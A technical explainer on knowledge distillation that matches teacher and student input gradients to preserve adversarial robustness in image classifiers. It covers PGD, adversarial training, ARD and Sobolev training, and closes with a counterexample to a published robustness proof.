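# Gradient-aligned knowledge distillation: matching teacher and student input gradients to preserve adversarial robustness

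## Distillation, input gradients and adversarial examples

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger trained network, the teacher. Engineers use it to get models that fit on a phone or run cheaply on a server. A student distilled in the usual way tends to keep the teacher's accuracy on ordinary inputs, but it often loses the teacher's resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered very slightly so that the model misclassifies them. Gradient-aligned distillation methods try to preserve this resistance by training the student to match the teacher's input gradients as well as its outputs. An input gradient is the derivative of the teacher's outputs, or of its loss, with respect to the input.

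Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and the definitions below apply to them. An image x is a list of pixel values from 0 to 1, and the model assigns it to one of K classes.

### The distillation loss

A classifier computes one score for each class, the logit, and picks the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

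The constant τ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution. Logits of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01 at temperature 1, and about 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19 at temperature 5.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave knowledge distillation its usual form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. They argued that a trained model's probabilities for the wrong classes carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW is unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far less likely to be mistaken for a carrot, and the label "BMW" omits this information. Raising the softmax temperature makes these small probabilities large enough to influence training. In a first test on handwritten digits, a small network trained only on labels made 146 errors. The same network made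 74 when it was also trained to match the softened outputs of a larger network, which itself made 67.

The loss has two terms. With p_S and p_T for the student's and the teacher's probabilities, and y for the true label, it is

$$L_{KD} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(p_S(x), y) + \alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T^\tau(x)\,\|\,p_S^\tau(x)\big)$$

Cross-entropy (CE) is the negative logarithm of the probability the student assigns to the true label. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the sum over classes of p_T log(p_T / p_S), and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The superscript τ marks probabilities computed at the raised temperature; the label term uses temperature 1. Raising the temperature scales the teacher term's gradient by roughly 1/τ², and the factor τ² compensates for this. The weight α sets how much the teacher counts relative to the labels. Hinton and colleagues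 got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the labels than on the teacher.

Both terms evaluate the student only at the training input x, not at nearby points.

### Adversarial examples and the attack radius

That omission matters because very small changes to an input can change a neural network's answer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that, for every network and sample they tried, an optimisation procedure could produce a barely visible change that made the network wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that might label a photograph "panda" but give another answer for a copy that looks identical to the human eye. The effect depends on the direction of the change. When Szegedy's group covered digits in random noise until people could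 hardly read them, accuracy was still 51%, whereas much smaller adversarial changes reduced it to zero.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the formal definition. Let f(x) be the vector of logits and c the correct class of an image that the model gets right. An adversarial example is an image x′ with

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x') \neq c, \qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^d$$

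In words, the model misclassifies x′, no pixel value differs from the original by more than the attack radius ε, and x′ is still a valid image with d pixel values. The largest change to any single value is the most common measure of distance, though others are possible. A common choice of ε is 8/255, about 0.031, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated radius.

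### Input gradients

An input gradient is a derivative with respect to a network's input, with the weights held fixed, whereas training requires derivatives with respect to the weights. Input gradients come in two main forms.

The Jacobian J(x) contains the input gradients of all the logits, with one row for each class. Its entry in row k and column i is ∂f_k/∂x_i, the rate at which logit k changes with pixel value i. For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, the Jacobian has 10 rows and 3,072 columns.

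The loss gradient g(x) is the input gradient of the cross-entropy for the true label, a single vector with 3,072 entries. It is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows:

$$g(x) = \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) = \sum_k p_k(x)\,J_k(x) - J_y(x)$$

The first-order expansion connects these derivatives to the model's behaviour near x. For a small change δ to the input,

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\delta, \qquad \mathrm{CE}(x+\delta) \approx \mathrm{CE}(x) + g(x)\cdot\delta$$

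Where the first-order approximation is good, the logits and the Jacobian at x determine how the model responds to any small change to x, so two models that share both will respond similarly.

The expansion also explains why tiny input changes can have a large effect. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that an attacker who can change each of n inputs by ε can choose the most harmful direction for each one. A linear output then moves by ε times n times the average size of its slopes. If a logit's gradient on a CIFAR-10 image has an average size of 0.05 per pixel value, a radius of 8/255 lets the attacker shift that logit by about 4.8, enough to overturn the lead of 5 over 2 in the softmax example. Random noise has no such effect because its changes mostly cancel out.

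The accuracy of the first-order approximation depends on how the model was trained. Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, added random noise of size 8/255 to CIFAR-100 images and computed the part of the output that the first-order terms miss. For three models trained to resist attacks, this was between 1.2% and 1.6% of the output. In a model trained the ordinary way, it kept growing during training. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly less linear along the directions attackers use than along random ones, so the error under attack is probably larger than these percentages.

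### PGD and adversarial training

If the loss were exactly linear, the worst change within the radius would be ε times the sign of each entry of g(x). Goodfellow and colleagues proposed exactly this one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each:

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(i)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(p(x^{(i)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

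The attack starts at the original image or at a random point within the radius. At each step it moves every pixel value by η in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then clips any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the range from 0 to 1.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD is less reliable against some later defences, where a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss can make it fail. In response, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new model and includes one attack that doesn't use gradients.

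PGD also serves as a training tool. Adversarial training, in the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation finds a harmful perturbation of each training image, usually by PGD, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the perturbed image correctly. Their CIFAR-10 model reached 46% robust accuracy. They also found that resisting strong attacks takes a considerably larger network than classifying clean images does. This is a problem for anyone who needs a small robust model, and it is the main reason to transfer robustness from a large one. Another reason is training time. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, needed 41 hours to adversarially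 train a MobileNetV2, a compact network for mobile devices, but only 5 hours to distil one on clean images with the same graphics card.

### Why equal outputs are not enough

A one-dimensional graph shows what the distillation loss does not constrain. The horizontal axis is the input, a single number. The vertical axis is the model's margin, the logit of the right class minus the logit of the other class, so the model is right wherever its curve is above zero. The training points are at the whole numbers. The teacher's curve is a flat line at height 1, so the teacher is right everywhere.

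The student could be the wave 1 + 2 sin(2πx). It equals 1 at every whole number, so it matches the teacher at every training point and its distillation loss cannot improve. But it is steep at those points, and moving just over 1/12 to the left takes it below zero. Requiring the student to match the teacher's slope of zero as well rules out this wave. It still allows cos(2πx), which has height 1 and slope 0 at each whole number and stays above zero until a distance of 1/4. Matching the slope triples the safe distance in this example, but the student can still be wrong farther away because a curve can bend away from its tangent.

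The same argument works in any number of dimensions. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (Shao, Yi and colleagues, 2021) considers the difference between the student's function and the teacher's. Perfect distillation makes this difference zero at every training point but doesn't constrain its derivative there, so the two models can predict different classes for nearby inputs.

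In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a student distilled in the ordinary way was much less robust than its teacher. The teacher was a WideResNet, a large image network, trained with a variant of adversarial training called TRADES. It had 56.68% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at radius 8/255, while the MobileNetV2 student had 5.97%. Clean accuracy did not reveal this gap, since the student scored 92.56% and the teacher 84.92%. Distillation did transfer some robustness, as the same student network trained without a teacher scored 0.00% under this attack. Adding a penalty on the difference between the two models' loss gradients raised the student's robust accuracy from 5.97% to 17.81%.

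Ordinary distillation can preserve much of a teacher's robustness, depending on the teacher and the weight given to the labels. Goldblum and colleagues distilled a robust ResNet18, a mid-sized network with 44.46% robust accuracy, into a MobileNetV2 using clean images and the teacher term alone. The student had 38.21% robust accuracy. This fell to 28.36% when they moved just 1% of the weight to the labels, and to 2.73% with equal weights. Meanwhile, clean accuracy rose from 76.86% to 92.14%. A WideResNet teacher with 56.61% robust accuracy produced a student with only 21.69%, even with no label term. Shao's group gave the labels and the teacher equal weight, so the 5.97% applies to one common recipe, not to distillation in general. A claim that distillation lost or kept robustness is hard to interpret without knowing the weight on the labels.

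### Adversarially robust distillation

The most direct remedy is to put perturbed inputs into the distillation loss. Goldblum and colleagues did this in adversarially robust distillation, or ARD, and later methods, including several that match gradients, build on its objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T^\tau(x)\,\|\,p_S^\tau(x+\delta)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(p_S(x), y)\Big]$$

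$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(p_S(x+\delta'), y\big)$$

For each batch, PGD searches for the perturbation δ that most raises the student's loss, using ten steps in the original experiments. The student is then trained to match, on the perturbed image, the teacher's output on the clean image. This is adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label. With α = 1, the setting used in most of the original experiments, the loss has no label term.

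The WideResNet teacher whose earlier student had 21.69% robust accuracy now produced a MobileNetV2 with 50.42%, compared with 46.90% for the same network under adversarial training alone. This took the full 41 hours of training. Newer teachers have produced more robust students, but the students are still less robust than their teachers. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, an ARD student had 53.27% robust accuracy under PGD and 49.49% under AutoAttack, while its teacher had 60.89% and 56.94%.

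### Two meanings of "preserved"

In papers on this subject, preserving or transferring robustness can mean either that the student is as accurate under attack as its teacher, or that it gives the same answers as its teacher on perturbed inputs, whether or not they are correct. Two models could each have 50% robust accuracy but succeed on opposite halves of the test set, in which case they would behave very differently despite their equal accuracy.

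A student trained with Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD) can be robust without inheriting its robustness from the teacher. ARD's target is the teacher's output on the clean image, so a student that matched it perfectly would not react to perturbations, even if the teacher did. When Goldblum and colleagues used the teacher's output on the perturbed image instead, both clean and robust accuracy fell. Some of their students surpassed their teachers. For example, a ResNet18 teacher with 44.46% robust accuracy produced a ResNet18 student with 51.21%. ARD also produced a student with 44.61% robust accuracy from an ordinary ResNet18 teacher, a kind of model that had scored 0.0% under the same attack.

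A student's robustness and its agreement with the teacher need different measurements. Robust accuracy is measured by attacking each model separately, so the teacher and student receive different perturbed images. Testing whether they give the same answers requires showing both models the same perturbed images, and the result can depend on which model the attack targeted.

Gradient alignment aims to make the student behave like the teacher. If the two models have the same logits and the same Jacobian at x, the first-order expansion predicts that they will give the same outputs on every small perturbation of x, whichever model the attack targets. The student is then robust near x if the teacher is, but it also makes the same mistakes there.

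## Which gradient to match, and with what loss

The full Jacobian is large, so most methods match a smaller target. The choice of target determines how much computation each training step needs and how far the student can still differ from the teacher near x.

### The candidate targets

Backpropagation computes the gradient of a single number, so one backward pass gives one row of the Jacobian or a weighted sum of its rows. The full Jacobian takes K passes for K classes. The table compares the main targets for an image with d pixel values, assuming the two models' logits already agree at x.

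| Target | Entries | Backward passes per model | What can still differ at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Jacobian | K × d | K | Nothing, to first order |
| Gradient of one logit | d | 1 | The gradients of the other K − 1 logits |
| Loss gradient | d | 1 | The gradients of individual classes, if their weighted sum agrees |
| Gradient of a random mix of logits | d | 1 | Every other mix, until training has sampled enough of them |
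| Gradient of one attention-map location | d | 1 | Other locations, and all later layers |

The Jacobian has 30,720 entries for a CIFAR-10 image. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and a usual input size of 224×224 pixels, it has about 150 million entries, or roughly 600 megabytes per image at 32-bit precision. Training takes more computation than the table shows, because the optimiser must also differentiate the student's input gradient with respect to the student's weights.

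Matching the gradient of only one logit, usually the correct class's, doesn't constrain the gradients of the others. An attack can then succeed by raising a wrong class's logit above the correct one's, even if the correct one stays the same. For example, a teacher with one input value and two classes might have a logit of 5 for the correct class and 0 for the wrong class everywhere. A student with logits 5 and 100(x − x₀) has the same outputs at x₀ and the same gradient for the correct class, but its prediction changes once x rises more than 0.05 above x₀.

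The loss gradient includes the wrong classes. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the formula for g(x) can take this form:

$$g(x) = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k(x)\,\big(J_k(x) - J_y(x)\big)$$

Each bracket is the rate at which a wrong class gains on the right one, weighted by that wrong class's probability. In the two-class example, the teacher's loss gradient is 0 and the student's is about 0.67, so a loss on the difference would penalize this mismatch. With two classes, if the teacher and student assign the same probabilities, matching g(x) also matches the gradient of the margin. With three or more classes, the two models can have the same weighted sum but different gradients for the individual classes.

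The weights also shrink as a model grows more confident. If the correct class has probability 0.999, the weights on all the wrong classes add up to 0.001, and the loss gradient is tiny even where the logits change sharply with the input. A penalty on loss gradients therefore has little effect on images that both models classify confidently, unless its coefficient is large.

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, matched loss gradients in distillation before anyone used the technique to transfer robustness. They treated the gradient as a map of the network's attention to each pixel. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) and Shao and colleagues' knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment (KDIGA) match the same gradient to transfer robustness.

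Zagoruyko and Komodakis tested loss-gradient matching on CIFAR-10 with a student of 0.2 million parameters and a teacher of 1 million. It reduced the student's test error from 13.5% to 12.1%, the same as ordinary distillation. Penalising the length of the student's own gradient, with no teacher, gave 12.5%, so much of the improvement may have come from smaller gradients rather than from matching the teacher's. These were single training runs, and the error rates are for clean images.

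The lowest error in that comparison, 11.2%, came from matching attention maps, which sum the squared activations across channels at each location in an intermediate layer. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2018) finds the location with the largest value in the teacher's attention map, computes the input gradient of the map's value at that location in both networks, and scales both gradients to length 1 before comparing them. This target doesn't constrain how later layers turn features into classes. The scaling also removes information about steepness, so a student whose gradient points the same way as the teacher's but is twice as long incurs no penalty, even though that value changes twice as fast in the student.

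### Matching outputs under input noise

Early work on gradient matching left open which distance between gradients to use. Srinivas and Fleuret derived one by analyzing ordinary distillation with small random noise added to the training inputs.

Write t_k(x) and s_k(x) for the teacher's and the student's logit for class k, and r_k(x) for their difference. Let ξ be Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independent for each pixel value. To first order,

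$$r_k(x+\xi) \approx r_k(x) + \xi\cdot\nabla r_k(x)$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives three terms:

$$r_k(x)^2 + 2\,r_k(x)\,\xi\cdot\nabla r_k(x) + \big(\xi\cdot\nabla r_k(x)\big)^2$$

Now average over the noise. The middle term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. The last becomes σ² times the squared length of ∇r_k, because the noise has variance σ² in every direction. Adding up the classes gives the result:

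$$\mathbb{E}_\xi \sum_k \big(t_k(x+\xi)-s_k(x+\xi)\big)^2 \approx \sum_k \big(t_k(x)-s_k(x)\big)^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_k \big\|\nabla t_k(x)-\nabla s_k(x)\big\|^2$$

Ordinary distillation with noisy inputs amounts to distillation on the clean input plus a penalty on the squared difference between the teacher's and student's Jacobians. Squared error on the logits therefore implies squared error on the gradients, weighted by the noise variance σ².

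The two sides are equal in a small example. Let the teacher be T(x) = 2x and the student S(x) = x + 1. At x = 1 both outputs are 2, so the distillation loss is zero, but the slopes are 2 and 1. Adding noise ξ to the input changes the outputs to 2 + 2ξ and 2 + ξ, which differ by ξ. With σ = 0.1, the average squared difference is σ² = 0.01. The gradient side is also 0.01, because the output difference is zero and σ² times the squared slope difference is 0.01 × 1.

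The equation is exact in this example because both functions are straight lines. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, are piecewise linear, so the equation is also exact for them as long as the noise stays within one linear piece. For a smooth network, the first-order derivation omits another term of size σ², which is the output difference r_k multiplied by the sum of its second derivatives. That term vanishes where the outputs agree, but it can matter early in training, when they still differ.

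The equation means that an engineer can pursue the same goal by adding noise or by penalizing gradients. Adding noise doesn't require computing input gradients, but each noisy copy tests only one random direction. The gradient penalty covers all directions at once but requires computing the whole Jacobian.

### The cross-entropy version and the correct-class shortcut

Most distillation compares probabilities with cross-entropy instead of comparing logits with squared error. Srinivas and Fleuret obtained a corresponding formula, in which p_T,k and p_S,k are the two models' probabilities for class k:

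$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[-\sum_k p_{T,k}(x+\xi)\log p_{S,k}(x+\xi)\Big] \approx -\sum_k p_{T,k}\log p_{S,k} - \sigma^2\sum_k \frac{\nabla p_{T,k}\cdot\nabla p_{S,k}}{p_{S,k}}$$

The new term rewards the student for gradients that point the same way as the teacher's. Srinivas and Fleuret judged cross-entropy penalties of this kind less stable than squared-error ones and found the same in practice. Squared error also worked much better for distillation and was easier to tune.

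They do not explain the instability in detail, but the formula suggests some causes. It divides by the student's probability, which is close to zero for most classes and makes the calculation numerically delicate. It also has no minimum, since the student can keep lowering the loss by making its gradient longer in the teacher's direction. This second problem arises because the formula drops a term of the same order that comes from the curvature of the logarithm. If the two models' probabilities already agree, restoring that term turns the part that depends on the student's gradients back into a squared difference:

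$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_k \frac{\|\nabla p_{T,k}-\nabla p_{S,k}\|^2}{p_{S,k}}$$

With either loss, the penalty requires the full Jacobian. Srinivas and Fleuret wanted to keep only its largest row, but finding that row would mean computing all of them. They instead used the row for the correct class, and suggested using the class with the highest output when there are no labels. This needs only one backward pass per model, but it loses the equivalence with noise, which requires the sum over all classes, and it does not constrain the gradients of the other classes.

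### Small training sets and noisy images

In their main experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret trained a nine-layer teacher on all of CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The teacher reached 64.78% accuracy. They then trained a four-layer student on between 1 and 500 images per class, where 500 is the full training set. The gradient term compared the correct-class rows. The table gives the student's clean accuracy in percent.

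| Images per class | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 5.69 | 13.9 | 20.03 | 37.6 | 44.92 | 54.28 |
| Labels and logits | 12.13 | 26.97 | 33.92 | 46.47 | 50.92 | 56.65 |
| Labels, logits and gradients | 13.78 | 33.39 | 39.55 | 49.49 | 52.43 | 54.57 |

With five images per class, adding gradient matching to ordinary distillation raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. The advantage shrank as the training set grew, and with all the data the gradient term lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. A likely reason is that with a large training set, the student already has to match the teacher's outputs at many nearby points, which limits its slopes, so the gradient term mostly uses up a small network's capacity. On a full dataset, gradient matching will therefore probably reduce clean accuracy somewhat, and is justified only if it improves robustness enough to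 compensate.

These results do not test the noise equivalence. Every loss term had a weight of 1, which would correspond to noise with σ = 1, far too strong for a first-order approximation. The experiment also had no comparison student trained on noisy inputs.

In a separate experiment without a teacher, Srinivas and Fleuret tested whether penalising the size of the Jacobian makes nine-layer networks resistant to noise. This penalty is equivalent to matching a teacher whose gradients are all zero. When they added Gaussian noise to the normalised test images at a level of 0.4, accuracy fell from 64.78% to 17.69% without the penalty, and from 61.37% to 44.96% with the strongest one. Dropout and weight decay gave no protection at this level, with accuracies of 15.77% and 13.76%. The experiment supports keeping gradients small, but it doesn't show that copying a teacher's gradients makes a student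 resistant to noise.

Gradient matching was harder to optimise in deeper networks. When Srinivas and Fleuret used a 34-layer ImageNet teacher to help train a nine-layer student on photographs of indoor scenes, training did not reduce the difference in output gradients at all. They suspected that the training signal faded during the second differentiation, so they matched attention maps and their gradients instead. Training reduced the gradient loss by 26% at the shallowest pair of layers they tried, but by only 1% at the deepest. Compared with matching attention maps alone, adding the gradients improved accuracy by 1.5 points with five images per class and 0.07 points with the full dataset, averaged over two runs. A gradient term can therefore have almost no effect, so it is worth recording whether it falls during training.

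### Sobolev training

Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, had already proposed matching derivatives as a general way of approximating a known function. The name comes from Sobolev spaces, in which the distance between two functions depends on their derivatives as well as their values. For a teacher T and a student S, the first-order version minimises

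$$\sum_i \Big[\ell\big(S(x_i), T(x_i)\big) + \ell_1\big(\nabla S(x_i), \nabla T(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

where ℓ and ℓ₁ measure the errors in the values and the derivatives. The general objective also allows second and higher derivatives, but these are zero almost everywhere for a ReLU network with a linear output.

An exact copy of the teacher always minimises this objective. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that this isn't true of the loss Zagoruyko and Komodakis used, which adds a gradient penalty to the label loss. In their example, each model outputs a constant and the label loss is the square of that constant. A student with half the teacher's constant has the same gradient, zero, and a lower label loss, so its total loss is lower than a perfect copy's. More generally, a label term can move the student away from the teacher even when the gradient term is working correctly.

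To avoid computing the full Jacobian, Czarnecki and colleagues match it along random directions. At each step they draw a random unit vector v, with one entry for each of the K outputs, and compare the gradients of v·T(x) and v·S(x). Both are single numbers, so each gradient takes one backward pass. If the loss squares the difference, its average over v equals the full squared Jacobian difference divided by K. Unlike the correct-class shortcut, this method eventually covers every class, although each step gives a noisy estimate.

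Automatic differentiation can compute the gradient of v·T(x) without forming the Jacobian. *Improved knowledge distillation by utilizing backward pass knowledge in neural networks* (2023) objects that computing the Jacobians before projecting them still takes a lot of computation, especially for language models with large vocabularies, but this applies only to implementations that build the matrix first. The remaining problem with many outputs is noise, because each draw of v is only one sample from a large space.

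Random projections can also measure gradient mismatch. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) compares SDXL-Lightning, a distilled image generator, with its teacher SDXL, using ten random directions for each of 100 text prompts, which took about three hours. The Jacobian error was exceptionally large for 16 of the prompts, and the difference between the two models' outputs did not predict it. This shows that a recent large model can produce outputs similar to its teacher's while its gradients differ greatly, although the paper studies an image generator rather than a classifier and does not address adversarial attacks.

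The gradient can also be projected on the input side. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) studies training in which the student receives the gradient only along a small, fixed number of random input directions. If the directions never change, most of the student's gradient is unconstrained. For example, ten fixed directions on a CIFAR-10 image would leave it unconstrained in the other 3,062.

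Czarnecki and colleagues tested distillation on networks that play the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. These networks, called policies, take recent screen images and output a probability for each action. The teachers had three convolutional layers and the students two. The researchers trained students on varying shares of 100,000 frames from each teacher's play and tested them on frames from other episodes. The loss combined the KL divergence between the two policies with a penalty on differences between the randomly projected gradients of their log-probabilities. In all three games, the Sobolev students chose the teacher's preferred action more often and had a lower KL divergence from the teacher's policy, especially with little training data. The gap was small in Pong, where the choice of action rarely matters. The researchers measured agreement with the teacher on ordinary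 game frames, not under attack.

Matching the gradients of log-probabilities instead of logits avoids penalizing differences that don't affect the probabilities. Adding the same function of x to every logit changes all the rows of the logit Jacobian, but it leaves the probabilities unchanged, and therefore the gradients of their logs.

In simpler tests on seven two-dimensional functions, Sobolev training greatly reduced the error on six. On the seventh, Ackley's function, which has many small ripples, ordinary training did better when data were scarce. The slope at a point on a ripple is a poor guide to the function a short distance away. Copying a teacher's gradients carries the same risk if the teacher's outputs vary sharply around the training images.

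In principle, a student can always match the gradients at its training points. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that for any finite set of points, and any values and gradients chosen at those points, some ReLU network matches them all. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) shows that training a two-layer network can achieve such a fit for chosen directional derivatives if the network is wide enough and the inputs are far enough apart. So when a real student fails to match the gradients, the cause is its limited size or the optimiser. Neither proof constrains the function between the training points.

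### Random noise and worst-case attacks

A student that matches its teacher under random noise will not necessarily match it under attack, because the noise equivalence concerns an average over directions, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for a linear classifier with d inputs, a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest effective perturbation to change the answer. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. The same relation holds for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found that a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs was at least 15 times as robust to random noise as to adversarial noise.

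Even a little freedom to choose the direction of a perturbation makes an attacker much stronger. Fawzi and colleagues also found that an attacker restricted to a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times the minimum. If m is 1% of d, the perturbation needs to be only about ten times the minimum.

The same gap affects the gradient penalty. Suppose the student's gradient for one logit differs from the teacher's by 0.01 at each of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. Gaussian noise with σ = 8/255 then makes the two logits differ by about 0.017, which adds only 0.0003 to the squared-error loss. An attacker with an attack radius of 8/255 can choose the sign of every pixel change and make the logits differ by 0.96, which can be enough to change the answer.

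Reducing the gradient difference to zero would remove both errors to first order. In practice some difference remains, and the average squared error doesn't show how much of it an attacker can exploit. The noise equivalence is therefore a good reason to match gradients with squared error, but neither it nor good accuracy on noisy images is evidence of adversarial robustness.

### Gradients with respect to the weights

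Several distillation papers use phrases such as "gradient space" or "gradient similarity" to refer to the derivative of a loss with respect to the student's weights, rather than its input. For example, if S(x) = wx with w = 2, the derivative of S at x = 3 is 2 with respect to the input and 3 with respect to the weight.

*Agree to Disagree* (Du, You and colleagues, 2020) distils several teachers into one student. The gradients of the teachers' distillation losses with respect to the student's parameters can conflict, so the method weights the teachers to make each training step reduce most of their losses. A version that needs less computation uses gradients with respect to the student's logits instead. *Student Customized Knowledge Distillation* (Zhu and Wang, 2021) computes the cosine between the parameter gradients of the label loss and the distillation loss, with the aim of switching distillation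 off for any batch where it would work against learning the labels.

Both methods compare gradients of different losses within the same student. They could not compare the weight gradients of a teacher and student with different designs entry by entry, because the two networks' weights do not correspond. Input gradients avoid this problem because they have one entry per pixel value in any network that takes the same images. Neither method constrains how the student's output changes with its input, so high similarity between the gradients they compare is not evidence that the student has kept the teacher's robustness.

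## What matched gradients guarantee about the student's robustness

Shao and colleagues argue theoretically that, under ideal conditions, a student trained with KDIGA is at least as robust as its teacher. The argument is correct for two models with the same Jacobian. But KDIGA matches only loss gradients, and with three or more classes, two models can have equal loss gradients and very different Jacobians.

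### The claimed guarantee

Shao and colleagues call a classifier robust at radius ε if no perturbation within that radius changes its prediction for any image in the training set D:

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta) = \arg\max_k f_k(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in D \text{ and all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The definition ignores the labels, so a model that gives the same wrong answer throughout the radius also counts as robust.

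According to Proposition 1 of the KDIGA paper, if the teacher is robust at radius ε, a "perfect student" trained with KDIGA is robust at least at radius ε. A perfect student is one whose whole distillation loss, including the label term and the gradient penalty, is zero on every training image in D. The proof also assumes local linearity, meaning that the logits are exactly linear in the input within the radius. For a ReLU network, the whole region within that radius of each training image must then lie inside one linear piece.

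The proof begins with the distillation loss. None of its terms can be negative, so a total of zero means that each term is zero. A KL divergence of zero makes the logits at x the same, except perhaps for a constant added to all of them, which never affects the prediction. A gradient penalty of zero means that the loss gradients are equal, and Shao and colleagues infer that the Jacobians are equal too. Local linearity then gives, for every δ within the radius,

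$$f_S(x+\delta) = f_S(x) + J_S(x)\,\delta = f_T(x) + J_T(x)\,\delta = f_T(x+\delta)$$

The student's output on every perturbed image equals the teacher's. Since the teacher's prediction doesn't change, the student's doesn't either.

If the Jacobians really are equal, the conclusion follows, but only for images in the training set, not for test images.

Shao and colleagues describe their assumptions as mild. But in a later workshop version of the paper, *How and When Adversarial Robustness Improves in Knowledge Distillation?*, Shao, Yi and colleagues acknowledge that local linearity is a strong assumption and "not necessarily true".

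### Equal loss gradients with different Jacobians

The error in the proof is the inference from equal loss gradients to equal Jacobians. If both models assign the probabilities p at x, the difference between their loss gradients is

$$g_S - g_T = \sum_k \big(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]\big)\,\big(J_{S,k} - J_{T,k}\big)$$

where the bracket **1**[k = y] is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Shao and colleagues argue that this sum can vanish only if every row difference J_S,k − J_T,k is zero, because the weights are not all zero. But a weighted sum can also vanish because its terms cancel.

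For each pixel value there are K row differences and one equation, which leaves K − 1 degrees of freedom. One of these is harmless, since adding the same slope to every logit never changes the prediction, but the other K − 2 can change it. That leaves none with two classes, and eight per pixel value with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, or 24,576 across all 3,072 pixel values.

The simplest counterexample has three classes and a single number as input. It is easy to check by hand, though it does not come from a published critique of the proof. Class 1 is the correct class, and the teacher and student are both exactly linear.

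| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at x, both models | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Logit at x, both models | 2.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher's slope | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Student's slope | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Student's logit at x + 8/255 | 2.08 | −3.14 | 3.14 |

The teacher's output is constant, so it is robust at any radius and its loss gradient is zero. The student's loss gradient is 0.1 × (−100) + 0.1 × 100, which is also zero. The gradient penalty is therefore zero, and so is the KL term. Yet a shift of 8/255 raises the student's third logit by 3.14, more than the 2.08 by which it trailed the first, and the student predicts class 3.

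The example needs a slope as large as 100 only because it has a single input value. On a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker who can change all 3,072 pixel values gets the same effect from a slope of about 0.03 for each value.

The inference does hold with two classes, because matching the loss gradient then also matches the gradient of the margin. The only exception is a slope common to both logits, which is harmless.

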